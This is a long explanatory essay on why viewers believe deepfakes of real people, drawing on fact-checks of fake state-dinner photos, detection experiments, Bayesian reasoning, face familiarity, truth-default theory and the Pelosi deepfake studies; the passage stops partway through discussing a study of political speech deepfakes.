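# How expectations about a person make synthetic images of them believable

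## What a viewer judges when looking at a synthetic image of a real person

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording, made or substantially altered by an AI model, in which a real person says or does something they never said or did. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which also includes AI-made landscapes and faces of people who do not exist. Some deepfakes contradict everything a viewer knows about the person, while belief-congruent fakes match what the viewer already believes. Whether a fake is belief-congruent depends on the viewer, so the same one can fit one person's beliefs and seem absurd to someone else.

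On 25 September 2026 an account on X posted a picture of a black-tie toast. Xi Jinping, Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sat in front. Jeff Bezos and six other business leaders, including the heads of Nvidia, Google and JPMorgan Chase, stood behind them. The caption urged people to remember the picture the next time they were at the gas station or struggling to afford food. On 28 September, *Fact Check* (2026) by Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, showed that the picture was fake. The site ran it through OpenAI's verification tool and found a SynthID, an invisible watermark that image generators embed in their output. Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, and reverse image searches found no credible source.

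But the scene resembled a real event. The White House had held a state dinner for Xi on 24 September, and the people in the picture were on the expected guest list. Anyone who had read that list had good reason to expect a photograph much like this one.

A second fake of the same dinner put Bezos at the head table. It carried a visible "Made with Grok Imagine" label, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of 25 September listed its mistakes. Genuine agency photographs show a ten-seat table with a red cloth, while the fake shows a very large table with a white one. The fake also shows the first ladies in the wrong outfits. Musk did sit at the real table, but Bezos did not. A viewer who had never seen the agency photographs could have caught only the label. Two months later, another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) covered a fake of Trump and Xi seated together at the APEC summit banquet while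 Vladimir Putin looked on from another table.

It is harder to say how common such fakes are. *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact checkers choose what to check, so this figure partly reflects their choices and does not measure the share of fakes among all the images people see. With the University of Westminster, the charity also assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, including audio and chatbot errors as well as pictures. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classed 94 of them as substantively false or misleading, but only 46 as having real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm.

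### Three questions in one glance

Someone looking at the toast picture judges whether it looks like a photograph, whether the people in it look like Trump and Musk, and whether these two would do what it shows. Viewers usually don't notice that these are separate questions.

A viewer judges from the picture whether a camera made it (by the light, skin texture, hands and background objects) and whether the likeness is good. To judge whether the person would have behaved as shown, the viewer relies on memories of guest lists, past behaviour, reputation and things friends have said. A forger needs a good image generator to get the light and the likeness right, but can make the conduct believable just by choosing a scene that people expect.

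The Perceived Deepfake Trustworthiness Questionnaire, which people fill in after watching a video, measures trust in the video's content separately from trust in its presentation. Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Psychology of Deception* how they built it. They gathered 419 candidate statements from older scales, interviews and an automatic item generator, cut them to 31 with the help of 13 experts, and gave those to 733 people in English, Italian and Slovene. Factor analysis, a method that groups statements people tend to answer alike, left 22 statements in two groups of eleven. The content group covers whether the information seemed plausible, fitted the viewer's previous knowledge and came from a reputable source. The presentation group covers flaws such as mouth movements out of step with the sound, a blurred face, or a voice unlike the person's usual one.

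The camera question and the likeness question both fall under presentation, and the conduct question falls under content. These matches are only approximate, because five of the eleven content statements are about the source of the video, and none is directly about whether the person shown would say such a thing. The questionnaire is also made for video, and a still picture has no voice or lip movement to judge.

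Still, trust in a video's content and trust in its presentation are linked to different things. People who got more of their news from social media, or who trusted the media more, gave higher ratings for content but not for presentation. Trust in content was the strongest predictor of whether people meant to like, share or recommend a deepfake, while trust in presentation was not a significant predictor. In a later experiment, 1,124 people in Britain, Italy and Slovenia watched real videos, good deepfakes or poor deepfakes arguing for or against climate action and immigration. How far their attitudes moved did not depend on the type of video. It was linked to trust in the content on both topics, but to trust in the presentation only on immigration. Plohl and colleagues conclude that, at least in politics, a plausible message matters more than a well-made video. The evidence favours this conclusion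 but does not establish it, because the researchers did not assign viewers to trust or distrust a message. People already drifting towards a view may have both rated the video higher and moved further.

The same team's detection study has a similar limitation. When the message fitted the speaker's real position and the deepfake was technically good, 30.9–36.6% of participants recognised it as fake. When the message clashed with the speaker's position and the deepfake was crude, 43.5–60.4% did. The researchers changed the message and the technical quality together, so the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from plausibility.

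### Seeing the difference and leaning one way

Most experiments on synthetic images test only whether viewers can tell if a picture came from a camera. Participants see a mixture of real and synthetic pictures and call each one real or fake. The percentage they get right depends on two things that psychologists measure separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a viewer tells real from fake, with 0 meaning not at all. Response bias is a tendency to answer "real" or "fake" whatever the picture shows.

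Suppose that one viewer calls 90% of fakes fake, but also calls 60% of real photographs fake. Another catches only 40% of fakes and wrongly accuses 10% of real photographs. Given equal numbers of each, both get 65% right. Both also have the same sensitivity, because their errors differ only in direction: the one is suspicious and the other trusting. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

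where H is the share of fakes the viewer calls fake, F is the share of real pictures the viewer calls fake, and z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Both viewers have a d′ of about 1.03. Their bias, c, is about −0.77 for the suspicious viewer and +0.77 for the trusting one.

The distinction matters when someone claims to have made people better at spotting fakes, because a warning can simply make them call everything fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a course improved discrimination, raising d′ by 0.36, while the shift in bias was small and not statistically significant.

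Studies conflict on how well ordinary viewers can tell synthetic images from real ones. A 2024 review by Diel and colleagues, which Plohl and colleagues summarise, pooled 56 studies and found 55.5% accuracy overall and 53.2% for images, not significantly better than guessing. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy among 165 users. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants identified about 30% of synthetic faces. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of face apart, was close to −0.5, which means they called real faces synthetic more often than they did the synthetic ones. Super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability with faces, had a d′ of about zero.

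By contrast, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* that 1,664 web users aged 20 to 69 averaged 85% accuracy.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão picked difficult cases on purpose, while Kim and Kim showed portraits one at a time, half of them real photographs and half AI versions made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. In a follow-up, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) add that people may be learning the tell-tale signs, though their data cannot test this. They also found almost no response bias at any age, but accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties.

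The 85% may not hold as image models improve. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites work in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced models. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, reports the same trend, with more realistic content leaving viewers fewer visible anomalies to go on. The public seems to sense this. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 3% of people found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine.

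The portraits in Kim and Kim's study came from a public collection of Flickr photographs, so participants had no reputations to judge them by. People know celebrities' reputations, but they can barely tell real photographs of celebrities from fakes either.

### How expectation and image combine

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what happens when a viewer has both an expectation and a picture. In its odds form it reads:

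posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely the viewer thought the image was to be real before looking closely. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence is if the image is real than if it is fake. The posterior odds are what the viewer should believe afterwards.

One viewer of the toast picture thinks such a gathering unlikely and starts out 20% confident that the image is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Another has read the guest list and starts out 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. If fakes look like photographs as often as real photographs do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither viewer's confidence changes. If real photographs look like photographs ten times as often as fakes do, the ratio is 10. The sceptic's odds then rise to 2.5, or about 71%, and the believer's to 40, or about 98%.

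Detection experiments suggest where real viewers fall between these cases. In the follow-up by Kim and colleagues, people judged 85.7% of real photographs and 15.3% of AI portraits to be real, so the impression "this looks real" had a likelihood ratio of about 5.6. At 54% accuracy, with errors equally common for real and synthetic images, the ratio is about 1.17.

| Likelihood ratio | Viewer who starts at 20% | Viewer who starts at 80% |
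|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 98% |
| 5.6 (85% accuracy) | 58% | 96% |
| 1.17 (54% accuracy) | 23% | 82% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 (an obvious flaw) | 2% | 29% |

At 54% accuracy, the two viewers are still almost sixty points apart after looking at the same picture. As generators improve, the ratio approaches 1 and the viewer's expectation has more influence on the judgment. Close inspection does not help if viewers disagree about what the details indicate. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* found that some people took certain features as evidence of a genuine photo, while others took the same features as signs of AI.

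Evidence from outside the picture can still strongly indicate whether it is real. If eleven of the most photographed people in the world had raised a glass together at the White House, a news agency would almost certainly have published a photo of it. The reverse image searches found nothing, which suggested that the toast picture was fake.

### Plausibility and wishful judgement

Relying on plausibility is often reasonable, because what a viewer knows about a person is evidence. A picture of a president at a banquet deserves less suspicion than one of the same president shoplifting. But viewers treat evidence that an event happened, such as the banquet's guest list, as evidence that a picture of it is genuine. Forgers also choose scenes that people expect, so plausible scenes appear in more genuine photographs and more fakes. A careful viewer would therefore trust a plausible picture less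 than its plausibility alone suggests.

Motivated reasoning differs from judging plausibility because the viewer judges evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. In terms of Bayes' rule, the wish changes the likelihood ratio, which is how strongly the viewer takes the evidence to favor one conclusion over another. In an unflattering image of Elon Musk, a viewer who resents billionaires overlooks an odd-looking hand, while an admirer of Musk treats it as proof of forgery. If the guest list that made the image plausible turns out to be wrong, someone relying on plausibility should change their mind, while a motivated viewer looks for another reason to keep the conclusion.

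People who dislike a politician usually expect worse of that politician too, so if they more readily believe an unflattering fake, the cause could be either the dislike or the expectation. Experiments on party loyalty have to separate these causes, which they cannot do by simply comparing supporters with opponents.

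## Whether knowing a face helps people spot a fake

Most people have seen hundreds of pictures of Donald Trump or Elon Musk and know those faces far better than any stranger's. To test whether this knowledge helps people spot a fake without bringing in reputation, an experiment can use pictures cropped to the head, which don't show what the person is doing.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, set out two opposing predictions. The first is that people should catch more fakes of the faces they know best, because they recognise familiar faces even in poor footage and notice small alterations to them. The second is that they should catch no more, and possibly fewer, because people who can recognise someone in bad light or ten years older have learned to tolerate a lot of variation, and may accept any image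 that comes close enough to the person.

### Celebrities made by ChatGPT

Kramer and colleagues ran four online experiments, each with different participants from five English-speaking countries. They made the synthetic images with ChatGPT, which passed instructions to the image generator DALL·E. For each image, they gave ChatGPT a real photograph to match, then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the result by hand so that picture quality would not reveal which images were synthetic.

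In the first experiment, 110 people judged 96 portraits of strangers, half of them real photographs from Flickr and half synthetic images of invented people. They got 43% right, which is worse than guessing. They correctly identified an estimated 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the synthetic ones.

For the second experiment, the researchers collected photographs of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked ChatGPT for a new picture of each in a different pose. They replaced the few stars it refused to depict. Each of 115 participants then saw 50 real photographs and 50 synthetic images, never both versions of the same person. The question above each picture named the celebrity. After answering, participants rated from 1 to 7 how familiar they had been with that face.

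Participants got 52% right, no better than guessing, with a d′ of 0.10. They correctly identified 70% of the real photographs and 32% of the synthetic images. Between the lowest and highest familiarity ratings, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on real photographs but fell from 34% to 29% on synthetic images. The drop is small, but the researchers' statistical model gave a 96% probability that familiarity lowered accuracy on the synthetic images.

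When the face was familiar, people said "real" more often, with the rate rising from 59% to 79% for photographs and from 66% to 71% for fakes. Greater skill alone would have improved accuracy on both, but accuracy on fakes fell. Based on these estimates, the bias towards "real" (measured by c) grows from about 0.32 to 0.68, and the ability to tell photographs from fakes (d′) moves from about −0.18 to 0.25. Familiarity therefore improved people's skill a little, from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. But the greater readiness to say "real" accounts for about three fifths of the gain on photographs, and it outweighs the extra skill on fakes.

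Kramer and colleagues think this is because people are more tolerant of errors in faces they know. Earlier research found that the better people know a face, the better a likeness they judge every picture of it to be, so a slightly wrong nose or jaw still passes. They also note that ChatGPT had probably trained on more pictures of the most famous people and may therefore draw them better. If so, some viewers may have been better at spotting flaws in the faces they knew but seen better fakes of them. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because participants rated their own familiarity and it wasn't varied independently of fame.

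### What one look is worth

Viewers judged real photographs to be real 70% of the time and synthetic ones 68% of the time, so the judgement that a picture looks real has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.68, or about 1.03. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 20% confident that a celebrity picture was real should be 20.5% confident after judging that it looks real, and someone who started at 80% should end at 80.5%.

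The table applies the same calculation to the least and most familiar faces, and to a third experiment in which viewers had reference photographs. Its last column gives the reverse ratio, which is how many times more likely viewers are to judge an image fake if it is synthetic than if it is real.

| Faces judged | Real photos called real | Synthetic images called real | Ratio for "looks real" | Ratio for "looks fake" |
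|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least familiar celebrities | 59% | 66% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| All celebrities | 70% | 68% | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Most familiar celebrities | 79% | 71% | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| All celebrities, with two labelled reference photos | 62% | 44% | 1.41 | 1.47 |

For the least familiar faces, both ratios fall below 1, which would mean viewers should believe the opposite of their impression, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Suspicion is most informative when the face is well known, because people seldom feel it about a genuine photograph of someone they know. Even so, a viewer who was 80% confident that a picture of a favourite actor was real, and then thought it looked fake, should still be 74% confident. The ratios are also averages, and Kramer and colleagues found clear differences between individuals.

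### Adding photographs to compare

In the third experiment, 127 people judged the same images, but each image now appeared between two other photographs of the celebrity, both labelled as real. Accuracy rose to 58% and d′ to 0.46. Participants recognised 56% of the synthetic images, up from 32% in the second experiment, but their accuracy on real photographs dropped from 70% to 62%. Part of the improvement therefore came from a greater readiness to call any image fake, and the bias towards "real" shrank from 0.49 to 0.10. But d′ also rose, so the comparison helped people see differences too. Familiarity still did little to help people spot fakes, as they recognised 55% of those showing the least familiar faces and 57% of those showing the most familiar.

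People checking a picture online rarely have verified reference photographs, so the fourth experiment removed the labels. Another 120 people saw sets of three pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one was synthetic, or that all three were real. Half the sets contained one fake. Participants got 41% right overall, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

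When a set contained a fake, participants picked it out 33% of the time, or 26% by the model's estimate. This is better than guessing, although Kramer and colleagues describe it as around chance. Participants accused a picture in only about half of the all-real sets, and someone guessing at that rate would pick the fake about one time in six. The unlabelled photographs therefore gave participants some useful information, though people still missed most of the fakes. Familiarity helped slightly, with the model's estimate rising from 22% for the least familiar faces to 31% for the most familiar.

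Checking a suspicious picture against a news agency's archive is closer to the third experiment, while scrolling through image search results, some of which may be synthetic, is closer to the fourth.

All the celebrity images in these experiments came from a single generator from 2024–25, and the researchers cropped them to the head and neck. Cropping removes hands, lettering and background objects that might have exposed a fake, so people viewing full pictures might do better. But participants knew that many of the images were synthetic, and the researchers barred mobile phones so that nobody would judge a tiny picture. Someone scrolling on a phone with no reason for suspicion would probably do worse. The celebrities also weren't doing anything, so viewers couldn't consider whether their behaviour was likely.

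### Strangers' portraits

Since late 2025, several other teams have measured how well people spot fakes among unfamiliar faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed forty faces for 2.75 seconds each to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, converted their portraits to greyscale and cropped them to the inner face, so that their 54 participants could not use hair or background. The table compares their results with those of the first of Kramer and colleagues' experiments and of two web studies, one by Pavão and one by Kim and Kim.

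| Study | Image generator | Viewers | Real photos judged correctly | Synthetic images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, strangers | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 110 | 62% | 20% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | 165 | 56% | 52% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | 54 | 65% | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 74% | 57% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 86% | 85% |

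Fakes from newer generators are not always harder to spot. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 2,203 students rate 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, trained on Flickr portraits. The students performed at chance, about 50%, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. Kim and Kim's participants did far better against more recent tools.

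Even within one study, accuracy depends heavily on the image. In Pavão's study, 26% of users judged the most deceptive image correctly, compared with 87% for the easiest. Users took 7.3 seconds on average. Quick answers were close to random, while users who took more than about ten seconds did noticeably better. But participants in Ivory and colleagues' experiment had less than three seconds per face and still reached 65% accuracy overall, so extra time does not explain much of the gap between studies.

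Accuracy also depends on the viewer and the device. In Kim and Kim's study, people using a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people using a phone. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age on phones but only about 0.2 on computers, though few older people took part on a computer. Phone users caught 80% of ChatGPT's portraits and 88% of Imagen 3's. Participants who felt more confident about spotting AI images tended to be more accurate (a moderate correlation of 0.41 on phones). The test was not trivially easy, since AI models scored between 58% and 93% on the same portraits. But Kim and Kim recruited through social media and rewarded players with a score and a title, which may have attracted people who expected to do well.

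*People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (University of New South Wales, 2026) reports that even super-recognisers were only modestly better than other people at spotting AI faces. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, says people are overconfident because the output of popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E leads them to underestimate what the most advanced face generators can do.

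Viewers scored 52% on celebrities, which is within the range of scores for strangers. In Kramer and colleagues' own experiments, viewers scored lower on strangers (43%), but the strangers' portraits were casual Flickr pictures, the celebrities' were publicity shots, and different people judged them. None of these studies showed the same viewers synthetic images of both celebrities and strangers, so the best evidence on familiarity remains the comparison between better-known and lesser-known celebrities within one experiment.

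### Familiar people on video

In some studies of video, by contrast, knowing a face did help people spot fakes. Nas and de Kleijn (2024), in *Conspiracy thinking and social media use*, showed 130 people, mostly young women from a Dutch university's participant pool, 174 clips of celebrities. In 115 of the clips, software had swapped the celebrity's face with someone else's. For each clip, participants said whether it was authentic and whether they knew the celebrity. They did better on people they knew, as did participants in two earlier studies that Nas and de Kleijn cite. A tendency to answer "real" is unlikely to explain the result, because the scoring counted both fakes called real and real clips called fake, and gave no credit for calling every clip real.

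Movement is a more likely explanation for the advantage than sound. A face swap puts one person's features on another's performance, so a viewer who knows how an actor smiles or holds their head may notice that the mannerisms belong to somebody else. Kramer and colleagues suggest that video offers extra clues, such as sound quality and the match between voice and lips, but these cannot explain the advantage here because the clips were silent. The fakes came from a 2020 collection, so the advantage may be smaller with newer video generators.

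A small experiment using many clips from the same collection again suggests that people are more tolerant of fakes when they know the face. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, report that 24 viewers accepted 32% of fakes of celebrities they knew, against 20% of fakes of people the experiment had only just introduced. They also accepted more genuine clips of the celebrities, 90% against 72%. As with the photographs, people said yes more often to a face they knew, whether or not the clip was genuine. But the researchers asked whether the person in the clip was, say, Barack Obama, not whether the clip was real, so a viewer could reasonably answer yes to a fake that showed Obama's face.

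With sound added, viewers can also use what they know about the speaker. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults in their twenties and thirties each watched four clips of public figures talking, two real and two fake, and ticked the clues they had used, which covered how the clip looked, how it sounded, and what they already knew about the person or event. They judged 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes correctly. Those who combined several kinds of clue tended to do better on real clips, though the groups who relied on only one kind were small. Combining clues made no reliable difference on deepfakes. Participants were about as confident about the deepfakes (3.56 out of 5) as about the real clips (3.57).

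## What the person is known to say and do

Viewers can compare what a public figure says with years of that person's earlier speeches, interviews and votes. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, has a theory about when people bother to make that comparison.

### Belief as the starting point

Levine argues in his truth-default theory that most people are honest most of the time, so listeners accept what others tell them. The thought that they perhaps shouldn't "does not even come to mind", he writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. He considers this habit sensible on the whole, because communication would break down if people checked every sentence, but it also benefits liars.

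People start to suspect deception only when something prompts them to, and Levine calls that prompt a trigger. The speaker may seem shifty or have an obvious motive to lie, a third party may warn the listener, or the listener may already know that the statement is false. For a deepfake of a politician, the trigger could be words that clash with everything the politician has said before.

The truth default differs from response bias because it describes how people think before anyone asks them whether something is real. Participants in the celebrity experiments by Kramer and colleagues knew that many of the pictures were synthetic, so they had already left the default, but they still tended to answer "real". In Levine's first deception experiment, which he ran with Steve McCornack in 1990, even participants they had made highly suspicious were also biased towards belief. Levine has never found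 the opposite bias in his own data.

If Levine is right, people catch fakes less often in daily life than in experiments where they are asked whether something is real or fake. The theory also complicates the use of Bayes' rule, which describes a viewer who weighs the evidence, because a viewer who finds a scene entirely expected may never do so. Levine (2022) applies the theory to political falsehoods and argues that people accept implausible claims more readily when the claims are repeated and fit both their own beliefs and those of the people around them. In *Automated Trust* (2026) he calls fact-checking the best way to establish the truth, but adds that people don't consider whether something is true unless a trigger prompts them.

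### Seeing and believing

The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008 that people also use a mental shortcut called the realism heuristic. They tend to trust video more than a written report, and to examine its content less carefully, because video resembles the world more closely. On this account, viewers believe a deepfake by default, and because it is a video, they are also less likely to look for reasons to doubt it.

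The evidence for the shortcut is mixed. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) reports two experiments in which people found audiovisual disinformation no more credible than the same disinformation in text. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises an experiment with 5,750 Americans in which deepfakes of public officials deceived people no more than headlines or audio did. Perhaps video makes a false message more believable only until the message itself arouses suspicion. Testing this requires keeping the footage the same and changing the words.

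### Three fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi

For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) worked with a visual-effects specialist to create three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible one, Pelosi called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had in real speeches. In one of the implausible ones she attacked her own party, and in the other she expressed sympathy for Republicans. All three used the same real footage, background and tone of voice, and participants rated the videos as similar in quality and negativity. A fourth group watched a genuine video of Pelosi.

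The research agency Kantar ran the experiment in July 2022 with 601 Americans, who each watched one video and then wrote a few sentences about what they thought of it. The researchers left words such as "credible" or "trustworthy" out of the question because these could have made people suspicious. They sorted the answers into four groups. Two people coded a tenth of the answers separately and agreed 95% of the time. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the three published figures.

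| What viewers wrote | Plausible fake | Implausible fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Wrote about something else | 19.3% | 22.3% |

In the Pelosi experiment, 39.2% of participants questioned or rejected an implausible fake, compared with 11.1% for the plausible one. The odds of doubt were 5.13 times as high for the implausible fakes (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 7.63). Whether Pelosi attacked her own side or sympathised with the other made no substantial difference. The experiment varied only the message, unlike the detection study by Plohl and colleagues, and it shows that the message alone can make a large difference.

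The acceptance rates are probably too low, because the answers in the last row included hostile remarks about Pelosi and disagreement with her arguments. People who argue with a speech have usually accepted that the speaker gave it.

Nearly four in ten viewers also believed a fake video in which Pelosi, a leading Democrat, spoke against her party or warmly of its opponents. One of them called it a "very strong statement". Inattention may explain part of this. At the end of the survey, between 72% and 75% of the viewers of each fake correctly remembered its message, and those who had not taken in what Pelosi said could not compare it with her record.

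### The same footage and different complaints

The researchers also counted the reasons people gave for doubt.

| Reason for doubt | Plausible fake | Implausible fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pelosi is insincere | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| The video seems artificial or manipulated | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| The words don't match her known views | 5.8% | 47.1% |

These figures include viewers who thought the speech was real but Pelosi dishonest, as well as those who doubted the footage. Hameleers and colleagues do not say exactly which group each percentage describes, so the contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single number.

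The middle row shows that viewers complained of manipulation nearly three times as often when the message was implausible, although the footage was the same. The strange message may have led them to abandon the truth default, check the lips and voice, and so find flaws that viewers of the plausible fake had overlooked. One participant noticed that the lip movements sometimes did not match the words.

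Alternatively, viewers may have decided from the message alone that the video was fake, then reported a technical flaw because that seemed the proper reason. The example Hameleers and colleagues chose for this row fits this explanation. The participant wrote that the video was "absolutely not a true and accurate recording" and so must be a deepfake, without naming anything wrong with the picture or sound. The row therefore includes people who inferred a flaw as well as people who saw one.

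The fakes may also have differed slightly in how well the lips matched the audio, because each script needs its own audio and lip movements. But their quality ratings were similar, so this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Showing people a genuine but startling speech would help separate the first two explanations. People who look harder should find little wrong with it, while people who work backwards from the message should report flaws even though it is real. The researchers did not vary how surprising the genuine speech was, so their data cannot distinguish the two.

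Viewers of the plausible fake noticed that something was off but attributed it to Pelosi. One wrote, "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress." Others thought she was reading from a script or had rehearsed the text, and one imagined a gun pointed at her. These viewers seem to have mistaken traces of the synthesis for a politician's insincerity. Levine has long warned that demeanour misleads people who try to detect lies, and here it misled viewers about whether the speech had happened.

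In a focus group that Solomon, Madsen and Zulato ran for *Unmasking political deception* (2025), participants watched a fake speech by Joe Biden. One thought it might be a deepfake because the mouth did not quite match the words. Another thought the odd impression came from editing between two camera angles. The study had only 13 people in three groups, but the exchange illustrates how easily a viewer who expects a real speech can find an innocent explanation for a flaw.

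In terms of Bayes' rule, the viewer's expectation may therefore count twice, because it sets the prior odds and also affects the likelihood ratio by changing whether a stiff mouth counts as evidence of forgery. A viewer who treats the second effect as independent confirmation of the first will be too confident.

### Dislike of Pelosi

Hameleers and colleagues classed 36.2% of all answers to the deepfakes as accuracy-driven, meaning that the writer questioned the video with arguments about whether it was true or authentic. Some people might have rejected the videos because they disliked Pelosi, but the researchers classed only 4.1% of answers as defensive, meaning that the writer rejected the video out of dislike or disagreement.

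However, people rarely describe their own bias, and an answer can combine the two motives. One participant who didn't believe "for a second" that Pelosi would say such a thing added, "She has no respect for Donald Trump or our country." The researchers used this answer as an example of a mismatch with her known views, but it also expresses dislike. The 4.1% is best read as the share who gave dislike as their main reason, and the real influence of dislike may be larger.

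Party membership had no significant effect on whether people judged a video to be authentic, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how well they told the fakes from the genuine video. But these estimates are very imprecise, so the experiment could easily have missed a large party effect. Calculated from the published standard error, the odds ratio between the parties could lie anywhere from about 0.55 to about 14.

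People who said they cared about accuracy were no better at telling the fakes from the real speech either, and they were slightly less likely to call any video fake. In *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), the same team showed deepfakes of a prominent Democrat to 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. But here, people who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong, found the deepfakes less credible. Pausing to check an obvious answer seems more useful for judging deepfakes than wanting to be accurate.

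That experiment also confirms the main result on a larger sample, since people found a plausible fake substantially more credible than implausible ones. The implausible fakes still damaged the politician's legitimacy more. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes later work by Hameleers and colleagues in which fact-checks did not undo all the harm.

### Doubts about a Dutch politician

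The team first studied reasons for doubt in the Netherlands. For *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), they showed 829 people a politician's speech as text or video, either authentic or forged to include a radical right-wing populist message. Participants found it hard to tell the deepfake from the related authentic video. When they had doubts, it was more likely because the message was far from reality than because of technical glitches.

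The Dutch experiment used a single forged narrative, so it could not show how doubt grows as a message moves further from the politician's record. The Pelosi experiment compared two degrees of departure from her record, "let us work together" and "my party has failed you." Hameleers and colleagues conclude that subtle distortions are more dangerous than blatant lies, but they did not test any messages in between, so these studies don't show where most viewers would begin to doubt, or whether there is a threshold at all.

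### Politicians people trust or fear

Viewers also have a general opinion of a politician's character. Ng (2022), in *An error management approach to perceived fakeness of deepfakes*, tested the effect of this opinion with 601 people, who watched real or deepfake videos of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Some also read a description of deepfakes. According to Wright's (2023) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the video was fake and, separately, that the politician's words in it were fake. They also rated how dangerous and trustworthy the politician was.

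On average, participants judged the fakes less realistic than the genuine videos. But participants who considered a politician trustworthy tended to judge his deepfakes to be as real as genuine videos, and those who considered him dangerous tended to judge his genuine messages to be fake.

Ng explains this with error management theory, in which people who are unsure prefer the mistake that would harm them less. Believing a fake of a trustworthy politician does little harm, so people give him the benefit of the doubt, but they don't give it to a dangerous politician. However, dismissing a dangerous politician's real threat as fake could do more harm than believing a fake one. The theory fits Ng's results, but without a separate measure of the harm from each mistake, it could have fitted the opposite results too.

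The wording of the question is also ambiguous, because someone who agrees that what Trump said "is fake" may mean that he never said it, or that he said it and it was untrue. A viewer who thinks a politician is dangerous probably also thinks that he lies. The abstract reports the effect of dangerousness only for messages, not for videos, which would fit the second meaning. The benefit to trusted politicians is clearer because it appeared for both the message and the video.

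Character and record can also conflict. When a trusted politician suddenly reverses a lifelong position, his good character makes the statement easier to believe, but his record makes it harder. Ng did not vary how well the words fitted the speaker, so the study does not show which would matter more.

### How something is said

The largest set of experiments on political deepfakes appears to contradict the Pelosi study. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) concluded that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. They ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, using 32 short speeches by Trump and Biden, half of them genuine. Participants read the speeches, listened to them, or watched them with or without sound.

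| What participants received | Accuracy, first experiment (voice actors) | Accuracy, third experiment (synthetic voices) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People who had only the words did little better than guessing. Adding picture or sound made their judgments more accurate, though less so when a text-to-speech program replaced the voice actors. This counts against a simple version of the realism heuristic, because video made the fakes easier to catch.

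But the researchers had balanced the speeches so that genuine and fabricated ones alike included some that fitted the politician's known views and some that did not. This was a sound way to isolate the effect of picture and sound. It also meant that a politician's record could give participants hardly any help. Suppose a viewer judges by the record alone and calls every out-of-character speech fake. With equal numbers of real and fake speeches, the viewer's accuracy is

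accuracy = ½ × (share of fakes that are out of character) + ½ × (share of real speeches that are in character)

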